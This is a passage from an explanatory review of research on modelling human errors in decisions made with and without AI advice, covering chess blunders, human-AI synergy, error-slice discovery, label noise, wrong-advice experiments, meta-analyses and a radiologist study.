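which is difficulty minus ability, as in item response theory, except that the difficulty comes from the position itself and needs no estimating.

The formula can't describe every position. Some positions occurred thousands of times, so the researchers could plot the blunder rate against rating for a single position. In several of the most frequent ones, skill made no difference, and in several others stronger players blundered *more*. In the paper's examples of this reversal, the player to move had a forced win and could at worst draw, so a long-term sacrifice doesn't explain it. An error model would need an interaction between rating and position to capture these cases.

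Time pressure hardly affected the blunder rate until players had about ten seconds left, then raised it sharply. But players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position with similar time left, probably because they thought longer when they didn't know what to do. Time spent therefore helps predict errors, but making players move faster would not improve their play.

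### How well each set of features predicted a blunder

To compare the features, Anderson and colleagues took the amateurs' 320,000 most frequent positions and discarded sound moves until half of the remaining 600,000 decisions were blunders. They then trained decision trees to distinguish blunders from sound moves.

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none (guessing) | 0.50 |
| time left | 0.53 |
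| ratings of both players | 0.55 |
| blunder potential | 0.73 |
| all difficulty features | 0.75 |
| difficulty, ratings and time | 0.75 |

The full set of difficulty features also counts the opponent's sound moves and blunders on the next turn. Among positions with the same number of legal moves and the same number of blunders, these next-turn counts alone reached 0.70 on average, and adding ratings and time gave 0.71. When only one move was sound, players blundered more if the opponent could easily fail to punish the mistake. When only one move was a blunder, the pattern reversed, and Anderson and colleagues leave open why.

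They also showed 720 visitors to chess forums two positions and asked in which one White had blundered. The visitors were right 69% of the time and the model 79%, although nearly all of the model's accuracy came from blunder potential alone.

Skill does help predict errors when the position is held fixed. The researchers trained a separate model for each of 25 positions with more than 500 recorded blunders. Average accuracy was 0.62 with ratings alone, 0.54 with time alone, and 0.63 with both.

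Skill may still affect the risk of error beyond the effect of difficulty, even though the accuracies in the table are identical at 0.75. Accuracy depends only on whether the predicted risk is above or below 50%. If a hard position puts the risk at 80% and a low rating raises it to 85%, the model predicts an error either way. A measure that scores the probabilities themselves would reflect the change.

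The result also can't be carried over directly to medicine, where Anderson and colleagues suggest asking the same question. Blunder potential is calculated from the answer key, but a hospital can't count how many of the available diagnoses are wrong before it knows the right one, so it has to use weaker signs of difficulty, such as blur. How well a feature predicts errors also depends on how much it varies in the data. In a clinic where cases are similar but doctors differ greatly in skill, skill might well predict errors better than difficulty does.

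### Ability alone and ability with an AI

For human-AI pairs, the model needs at least one more ability. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, fitted an item response model to data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI. In simplified form, it looks like this:

alone: log-odds(correct) = θ − b
with AI: log-odds(correct) = κ + m − b

Here θ is the person's ability alone, κ their ability to work with an AI, m the contribution of the particular AI model, and b the difficulty of the question. Riedl and Weidmann report that GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, only modestly more than the 23 points from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. *ChatBench*, which collected answers to 396 questions from people alone, AI alone and both together, likewise found that the accuracy of an AI answering alone did not predict the accuracy of people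 using it.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports that the evidence favoured two separate abilities over a single one, by 50.9 on a score for predictive accuracy (standard error 10.2). Theory of mind, the ability to infer what others know and think, predicted κ but not θ.

People also improved on questions the AI failed alone, which suggests they did more than copy its right answers. Those who gained most on these questions tended to gain most on the others too (a correlation of 0.80, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.96). Some of the improvement came on questions that neither could solve alone. These cases belong in the row "shared error, then corrected" in the table of joint outcomes, which stays empty if the person just picks one of two answers but which a conversation can apparently fill. However, an AI that fails a question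 on its own may still produce the right answer when a user rephrases the question or asks again, so copying could still explain some of these gains.

Adding interactions between user and difficulty didn't improve the predictions, yet Riedl and Weidmann report that less able people gained the most from AI. Both can be true, because the same gain in log-odds adds more percentage points in the middle of the scale. A gain of 1.5 raises one person from 30% to 66% but another from 80% to 95%. Regression to the mean can also exaggerate the gains of people who scored low without AI.

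Similar models can describe people's beliefs as well as their answers. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses item response theory to model how people perceive AI teammates. These estimates could be user features in a model of over-reliance, since someone who overestimates an AI's ability on a topic has a reason to follow its advice on that topic.

### Predicting which wrong answer

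The models so far predict only whether an answer is wrong. *A Bayesian Framework for Modeling Human Evaluations* (Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues, 2015) groups decision-makers, and the items they judge, by their features to find patterns in the mistakes, but it needs a separate pattern-mining step to describe them. Its successor, *Confusions over Time* (Lakkaraju and Leskovec, 2016), describes each group by a typical member and its most important features. For each pair of a decision-maker group and an item group, it estimates a table of confusion probabilities for each year, such as the probability that a certain kind of doctor prescribes a mild drug to a certain kind of patient who needs a strong one.

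One study applied an error-prediction model to 252 judges who set bail for 250,500 defendants, 48 doctors who treated about 60,000 asthma patients, and 74 managers who approved or denied about 50,000 insurance requests. The model was given the right answer for only 5% of the items and inferred the rest, along with how the decision-makers confused one answer with another. Assuming that the right answers can be inferred this way is a strong assumption for the bail data, where each defendant had only one judge and there was no second opinion to compare. If nearly all judges made the same mistake about a kind of defendant, the model could treat that mistake as the right answer unless the known 5% corrected it. Court outcomes also suffer from selective labels, since nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done on release. These records contain no AI advice, but an analyst could add the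 AI's output to the features of each item.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce individual wrong answers to puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model edited a few lines of a correct program, and the researchers kept every edited version that produced exactly that answer. They found at least one such version for 49% of the human errors they tried and for about half of the errors by AI models.

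The resulting programs suggest how people went wrong. About 21% of the reproduced human attempts matched a rule that fits some of the examples but not all. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, the programs for human errors were also 19% shorter than the correct ones. Editing tends to shorten programs, but when the same procedure was applied to right answers, the programs became only 5% shorter. LeGris and colleagues conclude that people often settle for rules that are too simple. But different programs can produce the same wrong answer, so a match doesn't prove that the person followed that rule. The study also modelled people and AI separately, so it doesn't show how AI advice would affect a person's faulty rule.

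### Finding groups of cases with many errors

When the analyst doesn't know which features matter, a decision tree can search for them. It splits the cases by the feature that best separates errors from correct decisions, then splits each part again, and ends with groups such as "blurred images read by beginners". Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), in *Towards Accountable AI*, built a set of tools called Pandora around such trees. They tested it on a system that captions photographs in three stages. A detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns these words into possible captions without seeing the picture, and a ranker chooses the best one. Crowd workers' satisfaction with the captions was the measure of success.

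Pandora first clusters the photographs by content, such as kitchens or snowboarding, and then fits one tree to each cluster and one to the whole set. The cluster trees predicted failures better than the overall tree and found problems it missed. The trees can use features of the photograph to show when the system fails, or features of its three stages to show how it fails. For example, a branch might show that the system nearly always fails when the detector often lists things that are not in the picture and few of the ranker's top captions are acceptable.

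Pandora explains a system's errors. To explain the joint errors of the system and its user, an analyst would use the final decision as the outcome and add features of the user. *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021) observes that the groups are only as good as the clustering. No search can find a kind of failure that is missing from the data, and the paper proposes collecting reports from users to find such failures.

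A decision tree puts each case in one group, so it can miss a group whose members are spread across several branches. Slice discovery measures the error rate in many overlapping groups, called slices, and lists those where it is unusually high. For tables of features, a program can try every combination of one, two or three conditions. For images or text, it can cluster numerical representations of the cases, but a person then has to work out what the cases in a high-error cluster have in common.

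This search creates a multiple-testing problem. Twenty yes/no features define 40 slices with one condition, 760 with two and 9,120 with three. If none of the 800 slices with one or two conditions truly differed from the rest, testing each at the 5% significance level would still flag about 40.

Chance also makes the worst slice look worse than it is. Suppose the real error rate is 10% everywhere and an analyst compares 200 separate slices of 50 cases each. About 85% of the time, at least one slice will show an error rate of 22% or more, and that slice's error rate will fall back to around 10% on new data.

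Dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests keeps the risk of any false alarm low, but it will miss many real problems. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict because it limits only the expected share of flagged slices that are false alarms. The most convincing check is to test the few worst slices on new data from other people. If many errors in a slice come from the same tired reader, tests that treat every decision as independent will overstate the evidence.

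### Shapley values and correlated features

Complex error models, such as combinations of hundreds of trees, have no coefficients, so analysts often interpret them with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. The calculation starts from the average prediction, adds the case's feature values one at a time, and records how much each changes the prediction. Because these changes depend on the order, each feature's changes are averaged over all possible orders.

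Suppose, as before, that blurred images come mostly from emergency cases read in a hurry, and that blur itself causes no errors. Readers err on 30% of emergency cases and 5% of others. Emergencies make up 20% of cases, so the average error rate is 10%. But 80% of emergency images are blurred, compared with 5% of the rest, so readers err on 25% of blurred images.

The model predicts a 30% risk of error for a blurred emergency image, 20 points above average. If blur is added to the calculation first, it accounts for 15 of those points and the emergency for the other 5. If the emergency is added first, it accounts for all 20 and blur for none. The Shapley values are the averages over these two orders, 7.5 points for blur and 12.5 for the emergency, so they attribute more than a third of the increase to blur even though blur didn't cause the errors.

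Another version of the method fills in the hidden features with values drawn independently of the known ones. In this example, it would give blur no credit, because changing blur alone doesn't change the model's prediction. But if the hospital never recorded which cases were emergencies, the model would have to rely on blur, and both versions would give blur all the credit. Shapley values describe only how the error model uses its features.

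Correlated features make simpler models harder to interpret too. In a logistic regression, the coefficients of two closely related features can vary widely from one sample to the next, even when their combined effect is stable. A tree usually picks one and ignores the other, so a feature missing from the tree may still be relevant. Nushi and colleagues therefore rank every feature separately and let the analyst refit the tree without a chosen feature. This shows which features could replace each other.

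### When the labels are wrong

Outside chess, the labels that record the correct answers contain mistakes. Suppose 5% of decisions on yes/no cases are wrong and, independently, 5% of the labels are wrong too. Among 10,000 decisions, 475 wrong decisions have a correct label and 475 correct decisions have a wrong label. The apparent error rate is therefore 9.5%, and half of those 950 apparent errors are label mistakes. In another 25 cases both the decision and the label are wrong, so they match and the decision is counted as correct.

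Label mistakes make up a larger share of apparent errors when decisions are better. If another group of doctors errs on only 1% of cases, its apparent error rate is 5.9%, and 84% of its apparent errors are label mistakes. The first group errs five times as often as this one but appears to err only 1.6 times as often. An error model will therefore underestimate the effect of whatever distinguishes the two groups. If the label error rate is known and the label mistakes are independent of the decisions, the analyst can recover the true error rate by subtracting the label error rate from the apparent rate and dividing the result by one minus twice the label error rate. For the first group, this gives (0.095 − 0.05) / 0.9, or 5%.

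Label mistakes usually depend on the case. If experts mislabel blurred images more often, blur will seem to cause decision errors even if the decision-makers read blurred images perfectly. Real errors are missed when the labeller and the decision-maker make the same mistake. If the experts who write the labels have seen the AI's output and accept its mistakes, cases of over-reliance will count as correct decisions, and the AI's influence will look harmless in the model's results.

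Labellers also differ in how readily they apply a label. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) discusses a set of dental X-rays on which dentists varied greatly in how often they saw tooth decay. Its rating model accounts for the difficulty of each item. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses item response theory to correct labels for such differences between raters. These methods can correct for one dentist's tendency to see decay too often, but not for a mistake that all the dentists make.

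Better labels for a small sample can help when some of the recorded answers are wrong. *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* proposes a model called Maven that combines a few expert labels with many cheaper crowd labels. Its estimates of AI performance are less biased than those from crowd labels alone and vary less than those from expert labels alone. For a model that predicts errors, the experts should recheck some of the apparent successes as well as the apparent errors, because a wrong decision that matches a wrong label is counted as a success.

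## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong advice

In decision records, the effect of wrong advice is hard to separate from the difficulty of the case. An AI tends to fail on blurred images, which people also find hard, so people might have made many of the same errors without its advice. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher decides when the AI is wrong. If the researcher randomly assigns participants to see right or wrong advice on an image, a difference in their error rates is an effect of the advice. Researchers can also randomly vary the type of mistake, its timing, or the difficulty of the cases where it happens.

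Many researchers invent the AI's output, which gives them full control over its errors. Others train a real model and choose which of its right and wrong answers to show. A third approach is to run a real model and accept whatever errors it makes. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) did this with 15 photographs of skin, which lay people screened for cancer with the help of a neural network. The network was right on 12 photographs, but it missed one of the three melanomas and raised false alarms about two of the twelve harmless moles. Participants tended to prefer a false alarm to a missed cancer, and how readily they switched to the AI's answer depended on their own first answer. But any conclusion about how people respond when the AI misses a cancer rests on a single photograph, so the effect of anything unusual about that photograph would look like an effect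 of missed cancers in general.

### The average result

The largest summary of such experiments up to 2023 is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It included only experiments that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. These 106 experiments, from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, gave 370 effect sizes.

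The effect sizes are values of Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation of participants' accuracy is 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means that average accuracy is about 2.3 percentage points lower.

| Comparison in the 2024 analysis | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
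| Pair against the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, for creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where the person was better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the two together did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Whether the AI gave an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference.

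The most informative result for an error model is the split by whether the person or the AI performed better alone. On a yes/no question, someone who follows the AI in a fixed share of disagreements, regardless of the case, will end up with an accuracy between their own and the AI's. A pair that beats its stronger member must have followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment with two tasks that used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the pair 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the pair 69%.

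Another, simpler explanation of these results is that people had little information to add. In Lai and Tan's review experiment, for example, people were right on 55% of reviews, so even a perfect judge of when to trust the AI could hardly have beaten 73%. The meta-analysis pools average accuracies and doesn't count the cases on which only the person or only the AI was right, so it doesn't show whether people lacked information or used it poorly. Whether the person or the AI was "stronger" also depends partly on which tasks and cases the researchers chose.

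The comparison with the better member is also slightly biased against the pair, because measured accuracies contain random error and the higher of two measurements tends to be too high. If a person and an AI are both right on 75% of cases and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points, the higher measurement will average 76.1%. This bias is largest when the two accuracies are close, so it probably explains little of the loss in experiments where the AI was clearly better.

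Publication bias is an unlikely explanation, because journals would be more likely to favour studies that report gains from combining people and AI, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out. But results varied greatly between experiments, and the features that Vaccaro and colleagues tested explained only part of this variation.

### The update for generative AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 release covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This interval overlaps with the one from 2024, so the results don't show that the loss has grown. In 2024, they had suggested using generative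 AI for creative tasks as a promising route to complementary performance. The new average is still negative, although it mixes creative tasks with decisions.

Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a result for the AI alone, so the comparison with the better member covers less than a tenth of the data. The paper warns that these experiments may differ from the rest.

Two findings differ from those of 2024. Experiments with explanations showed larger improvements over the person alone, and experiments that divided the task between the person and the AI showed better results on both comparisons. In 2024, only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few for a conclusion. But the new analysis tests one feature at a time, so other properties of the experiments that divided the task may explain their better results.

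The AI agents may also have missed papers or misread numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second agent, built on a different family of models, checked a random sample. They acknowledge that agreement between the two agents is weak evidence of accuracy if both make the same mistakes.

### False alarms and misses

Two AI systems with the same accuracy can affect people differently if one's errors are mostly false alarms and the other's are mostly misses. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research. Players watch a video of a blood vessel in a mouse's brain and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled.

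After 20 practice videos, each player judged 40 videos alone, 40 with AI advice and feedback on every answer, and 40 with advice but no feedback. The researchers made up the advice so that it was right on 75% of videos. For one group of players, the AI was equally accurate on stalled and flowing vessels. For another, it detected 95% of stalled vessels but called 45% of flowing ones stalled. For the remaining group, it missed 45% of stalled vessels but called only 5% of flowing ones stalled.

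Working alone, players recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. An AI that raises false alarms, calling flowing vessels stalled, therefore errs mostly on videos that people get right. If human and AI errors are independent within each kind of video, these rates give the expected number of shared errors.

| The AI's errors | Expected shared errors, % of videos | Wrong advice accepted, all players | Mid-performers alone | Mid-performers with AI |
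|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly false alarms | 6.7 | 32% | 70% | 80% |
| balanced | 8.5 | 44% | 66% | 70% |
| mostly misses | 10.3 | 52% | 68% | 72% |

The groups ranked in the order predicted from the expected shared errors in how often players accepted wrong advice, and the difference between the false-alarm and miss groups was statistically significant. But the type of error had no significant effect on accuracy across all players. An effect appeared only among 33 "mid-performers", who had averaged 68% alone. Six of the eight mid-performers in the false-alarm group scored above the AI's 75%, compared with two of 12 in the balanced group and five of 13 in the miss group.

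This is weak evidence because it comes from eight people in a subgroup that the researchers formed from the players' scores. Their test for the effect of error type also compares the groups' accuracy over both stages, with and without AI, and the false-alarm group was already more accurate without AI. Accuracy rose by 10, 4 and 4 points with AI, and a test of the difference between these gains would have been more relevant.

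The false-alarm group apparently benefited without knowing how the AI erred. After the last stage, 62% of players thought that their AI made equal numbers of errors on both kinds of video, and this share was similar whichever AI they had used. Many said that they followed the advice only when unsure. With this strategy, an AI that is accurate where people tend to make mistakes will help them even if they don't know its error pattern.

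### Does skill help people use advice?

The same experiment offers a check on Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation that better performers know better when to trust an AI. The nine most accurate players accepted about 91% of right advice and rejected 80% of wrong advice, compared with 77% and 36% for the 16 least accurate. But the best players were right on 88% of videos both with and without the AI, so they gained nothing measurable from an AI that was less accurate than they were. Their high rates may simply mean that they already knew the answers, since players didn't give their own judgement before seeing the advice.

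The least accurate players improved from 51% to 67%. Sorting people by a test score can produce such a gain by chance, because some of those at the bottom were unlucky in that test and will do better in the next. Scores on the 20 practice videos, which the researchers didn't use for the sorting, suggest that luck played only a small part. The three groups scored 53%, 68% and 83% on those videos, against 51%, 68% and 88% in the stage used for sorting, so the weakest players' gain looks real. For the best players, 88% may slightly overestimate what they could do alone, so the AI could have helped them a little without any visible change in their score.

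### Learning where the AI fails

Some patterns of AI error are easier for people to learn than others. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied this with a game in which workers check objects on an assembly line for defects. For each object, an AI called Marvin makes a recommendation. The worker can accept it, earning 4 cents if it is right and losing 16 if it is wrong, or press a "compute" button that gives the right answer but pays nothing. The rule for what counts as defective is random, so workers can't solve the task themselves, and feedback is their only way to learn when Marvin errs.

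In the simplest version, Marvin is wrong about every object that fits a rule, such as "small and a circle", and about no others. In one such game, a worker first learned to override Marvin on small red circles, was then surprised by its errors on small blue ones, and worked out only after about 45 rounds that colour didn't matter. Workers earned less when the errors followed two such rules instead of one, and when the objects had more visible features. They earned more when a single rule had more conditions, because the errors were then limited to more specific objects.

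Random exceptions also made the pattern of Marvin's errors harder for workers to learn. When Marvin erred on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the rule and on none of the objects that didn't, the share of workers making the best choice still rose with experience. When Marvin also erred on 15% of the objects that didn't fit the rule, that share stayed near 50%.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that people struggle to learn such a pattern, but the payments may also have contributed to the result. Accepting Marvin's advice earned 4 cents when he was right and lost 16 cents when he was wrong. Outside the rule, accepting it earned 4 cents each time if he was always right, but only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average if he was wrong 15% of the time. Some workers may have pressed "compute" out of caution even though they had learned the rule.

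The study had 25 workers per condition, and the researchers removed the lowest-earning quarter as probable spam. Since earnings depended on learning the pattern, this probably also removed people who had tried and failed to learn it, so the results overstate how well people learn.

The researchers recommend preferring a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to predict. An earlier experiment of theirs supports the idea that users and an AI can perform worse together after an update, even if the new version is more accurate overall, when it errs on cases where users have learned to trust it. In an error model, the same AI output can therefore carry a different risk just after an update than it did before.

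The game leaves out the person's own ability, which would often limit the damage from wrong advice in practice. Users had to know Marvin's error pattern to do well, whereas the players in the experiment by Inkpen and colleagues could catch many of the AI's errors by looking at the video.

### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Generative AI often fails on tasks that people find easy, such as counting the letters in a word, and succeeds on tasks they find hard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to reduce people's reliance on the AI more than errors on hard tasks would. Earlier studies had found that people rate an AI as less accurate after it fails at something easy.

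In one experiment, 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five attempts failed, and the failures were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success earned 50 cents. They could use it only if their bid was at least as high as a random price, in which case they paid that price and wrote a prompt. Under these rules, the best bid for someone who doesn't mind risk is 50 cents times the probability of success.

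| Failures in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Best bid if the tool keeps the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Participants bid less when they had seen more failures, but the bids dropped by only 6 cents while the expected reward dropped by 20. Participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their skill, which would explain low bids but not why the failures made so little difference. If doubt had reduced all bids in proportion, a bid of 27 cents after one failure would have fallen to 15 cents after five. The bids may have dropped so little partly because ten attempts are a small sample, so it is reasonable not to change one's opinion of a tool too much.

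Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimate was precise enough to make a large effect unlikely. People reported losing slightly more confidence in AI after failures on easy diagrams, but this didn't clearly affect their bids.

Participants also saw a summary of the results, such as the percentage of failures, before they bid, which may have drawn their attention to the number of failures and away from the pattern. The average bid can't show whether people learned the pattern, because someone who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams could sensibly bid less for easy ones and more for hard ones, which would leave their average unchanged.

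### Errors on one task and trust in another

People who use an AI for several tasks may judge it on one task by how well it did on another. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 611 people, who predicted how much water two invented crops would need based on sunshine, temperature and wind. Participants got a hint about which numbers to look at for the easy crop, but had to find the rule themselves for the hard one.

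Participants first saw 20 past rounds with the AI's predictions and the right answers, then practised for ten rounds with feedback. In the ten rounds that counted, they made their own prediction for each crop and decided, without seeing the AI's prediction, whether to submit it instead. Some participants had an AI that made the best possible predictions for both crops. For others, the researchers added large errors to the AI's predictions for one crop.

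Errors on the hard crop made people trust the AI less on the easy crop, although its predictions for the easy crop were as good as before. They delegated 35% of easy predictions to the AI instead of 46% when the crops' water needs varied randomly by small amounts every time, and 41% instead of 52% when the variation was rare but large.

Errors on the easy crop had a different effect. Under small, steady variation, people delegated 73% of their hard-crop predictions, not significantly less than the 78% they delegated to an AI without added errors. Under rare, large variation, they delegated 82%, compared with 71% without added errors. The researchers hadn't expected this increase. The AI may have looked better at the hard crop by contrast with its failures on the easy one.

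Erlei and colleagues also varied the type of AI error, but always together with the random variation in the crops' needs. When the variation was small and steady, the added errors were large and affected half of the predictions. When the variation was rare and large, the added errors were moderate and affected every prediction. The average size of the added errors was the same in both settings. The data therefore can't show whether the reversal came from the type of AI error or from the environment.

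With rare variation, 80% of outcomes followed the rule exactly. Participants were more confident in their own hard-crop predictions in this setting than with steady variation (2.42 against 2.08 on a five-point scale), but their predictions were worse, missing by 13.8 units on average instead of 12.0. The AI without added errors missed by about 2.5 units in both settings, so participants who kept their own predictions made larger errors on average than if they had followed it.

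This is a reliance loss, because participants decided whether to use the AI before they could see its answer on the case. An error model that includes only the AI's accuracy on the current task would miss part of this loss, so it would also need the AI's visible record on similar tasks as a system feature. It is uncertain how far the effect extends. Predicting water needs for one crop is much like predicting them for another, so people may have judged the AI's skill at irrigation in general. They might not carry over a judgement from reading X-rays to writing letters.

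### Biased advice and the participants' own knowledge

The choice of cases can complicate what counts as "wrong" reliance, as in the disease experiment by von Felten and colleagues. On the full test set, the model trained on balanced data was right 82% of the time, and the one trained on too many dengue cases was right 73% of the time. To give participants equal experience of right and wrong advice, the researchers showed 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, so both appeared to be right half the time. Participants always gave their own diagnosis first.

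People who started with a wrong diagnosis switched to the AI's right one in 55% of cases on average with the balanced model, but in only 12% with the dengue-heavy model. People who started with a right diagnosis kept it against the AI's wrong advice in 58% of cases with the balanced model and 75% with the dengue-heavy model. The researchers suggest that people noticed the bias and then ignored the AI even when it was right.

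But the participants also had a good reason to reject advice that a patient had dengue. They were told in the instructions that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe, and that the common cold was the most prevalent human disease. Yet a disproportionate number of the cases shown with the dengue-heavy model were dengue patients. Someone who applied the stated frequencies to vague symptoms would therefore often reject "dengue" and count as under-relying. Part of the drop from 55% to 12% may reflect participants' sensible use of the information they had.

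However, not everyone resisted the wrong advice. Participants diagnosed dengue more often after seeing the dengue-heavy model's advice, and over time they also did so more often before seeing the advice on a case. They received no feedback on the right answers, so the AI's earlier advice is the most likely cause of this change. The researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plan, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds, a person's first judgement after 50 cases may already contain some of the AI's bias and so may not show what they would do without AI. An analyst would then count over-reliance as a shared error.

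### From the experiment to practice

Researchers usually need an AI that errs often to observe enough wrong advice in a short session. The AI was wrong on 20% of the skin photographs, 25% of the blood-vessel videos and 50% of the disease cases. An AI in regular use may err much less often, and reweighting the results for its lower error rate isn't enough, because the rate at which people accept wrong advice may also change. Suppose people accept 40% of wrong advice in an experiment where half of all advice is wrong. They then accept wrong advice in 20% of all cases. With an AI that errs on 5% of cases, the same acceptance rate would give 2%. But users who rarely see an error may stop checking and accept 80% of wrong advice, which would give 4%.

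Feedback also affects how users rate an AI. After a stage in which players of Stall Catchers learned the right answer each time, they rated the AI's performance at 2.45 out of 5 and their own at 3.19. After the next stage, without feedback, they rated the AI at 3.32 and themselves at 3.06, although the AI's accuracy was 75% in both stages. A doctor may learn whether a diagnosis was right only months later or not at all, so experiments with immediate feedback probably overstate how well users keep track of an AI's errors.

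The stakes are also lower. A wrong choice cost Marvin's users 16 cents, and all participants in the disease experiment received the full accuracy bonus whatever their answers. Higher stakes could make people more careful, but they could also change which mistakes people prefer, as with the false alarms in skin cancer screening. Many participants are paid online workers. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, such workers benefited less from AI than other people did.

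Even a perfectly realistic experiment would measure only the average effect of wrong advice. Suppose 20% of people misread an image without advice and 50% misread it with wrong advice. Of every 100 people who see the wrong advice, 50 then err, and at least 30 of these would have been right without it. The number could be as high as 50 if the advice also led the 20 who would have erred alone to the right answer, perhaps by making them look again. The advice therefore made the difference in 60% to 100% of the errors, but the experiment can't show which ones. Recording each person's judgement before they see the advice narrows this down, although someone who then gave up a right answer might have done so anyway on a second look at the image.

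## Experiments with radiologists: separating skill, information and belief errors

A radiologist who misses a finding despite an AI's help may have read the image badly, lacked information about the patient, or misjudged how informative the AI's output was. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these causes, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history.

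### The experiment

The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each possible finding. The clinical history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. This information can clarify an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy area in the lung is probably pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

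For each finding, the radiologists gave a probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs ("airspace opacity") and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, provided the reference standard after seeing both the X-ray and the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50%.

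Radiologists are expensive to recruit and differ widely in skill, so the researchers compared each one's answers under different conditions. They did this in three ways:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each of the four combinations of AI and history, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four combinations, in four sessions at least two weeks apart. AI predictions from an earlier session didn't affect their later answers, so the breaks seem to have been long enough.
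- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it. They had no earlier AI prediction to remember, but the effect of the AI is mixed with the effect of a second look.

### What the AI and the history changed

The AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. Given one X-ray with a finding and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the right one 85% of the time. A statistical rule that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own answer reached 88%, which would beat 86% of the radiologists. So the radiologists had information that the AI's predictions didn't capture, and a radiologist working with the AI could in principle do better than the AI alone.

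When the radiologists saw only the X-ray, their probabilities were on average 0.226 away from the reference standard, on a scale from 0 to 1. Clinical history reduced this distance by 4%. AI predictions increased it by 0.003, which could easily be chance (the standard error was 0.004). The predictions still influenced the radiologists, reducing the distance between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. They also took about 4% longer per patient when they saw the predictions. Giving some of them the chance to win a $120 bonus for accurate probabilities made no significant difference to their accuracy.

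The average effect of nearly zero combines effects in opposite directions. When the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, assistance brought radiologists closer to the standard. When the AI was uncertain, giving a probability in the middle of the range, assistance made radiologists' probabilities and decisions worse. Assistance also seemed to help when radiologists were unsure without it, and to harm when they were confident that a finding was absent.

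On average, more information can't hurt someone who uses it correctly. Uncertain predictions made the radiologists' decisions worse, so the radiologists must have made mistakes in combining the AI's information with their own.

### The belief-updating equation

To describe these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues adapt an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

log [p(ω=1 | A, H) / p(ω=0 | A, H)] = b · log [π(A | ω=1, s̃) / π(A | ω=0, s̃)] + d · log [π(ω=1 | H) / π(ω=0 | H)]

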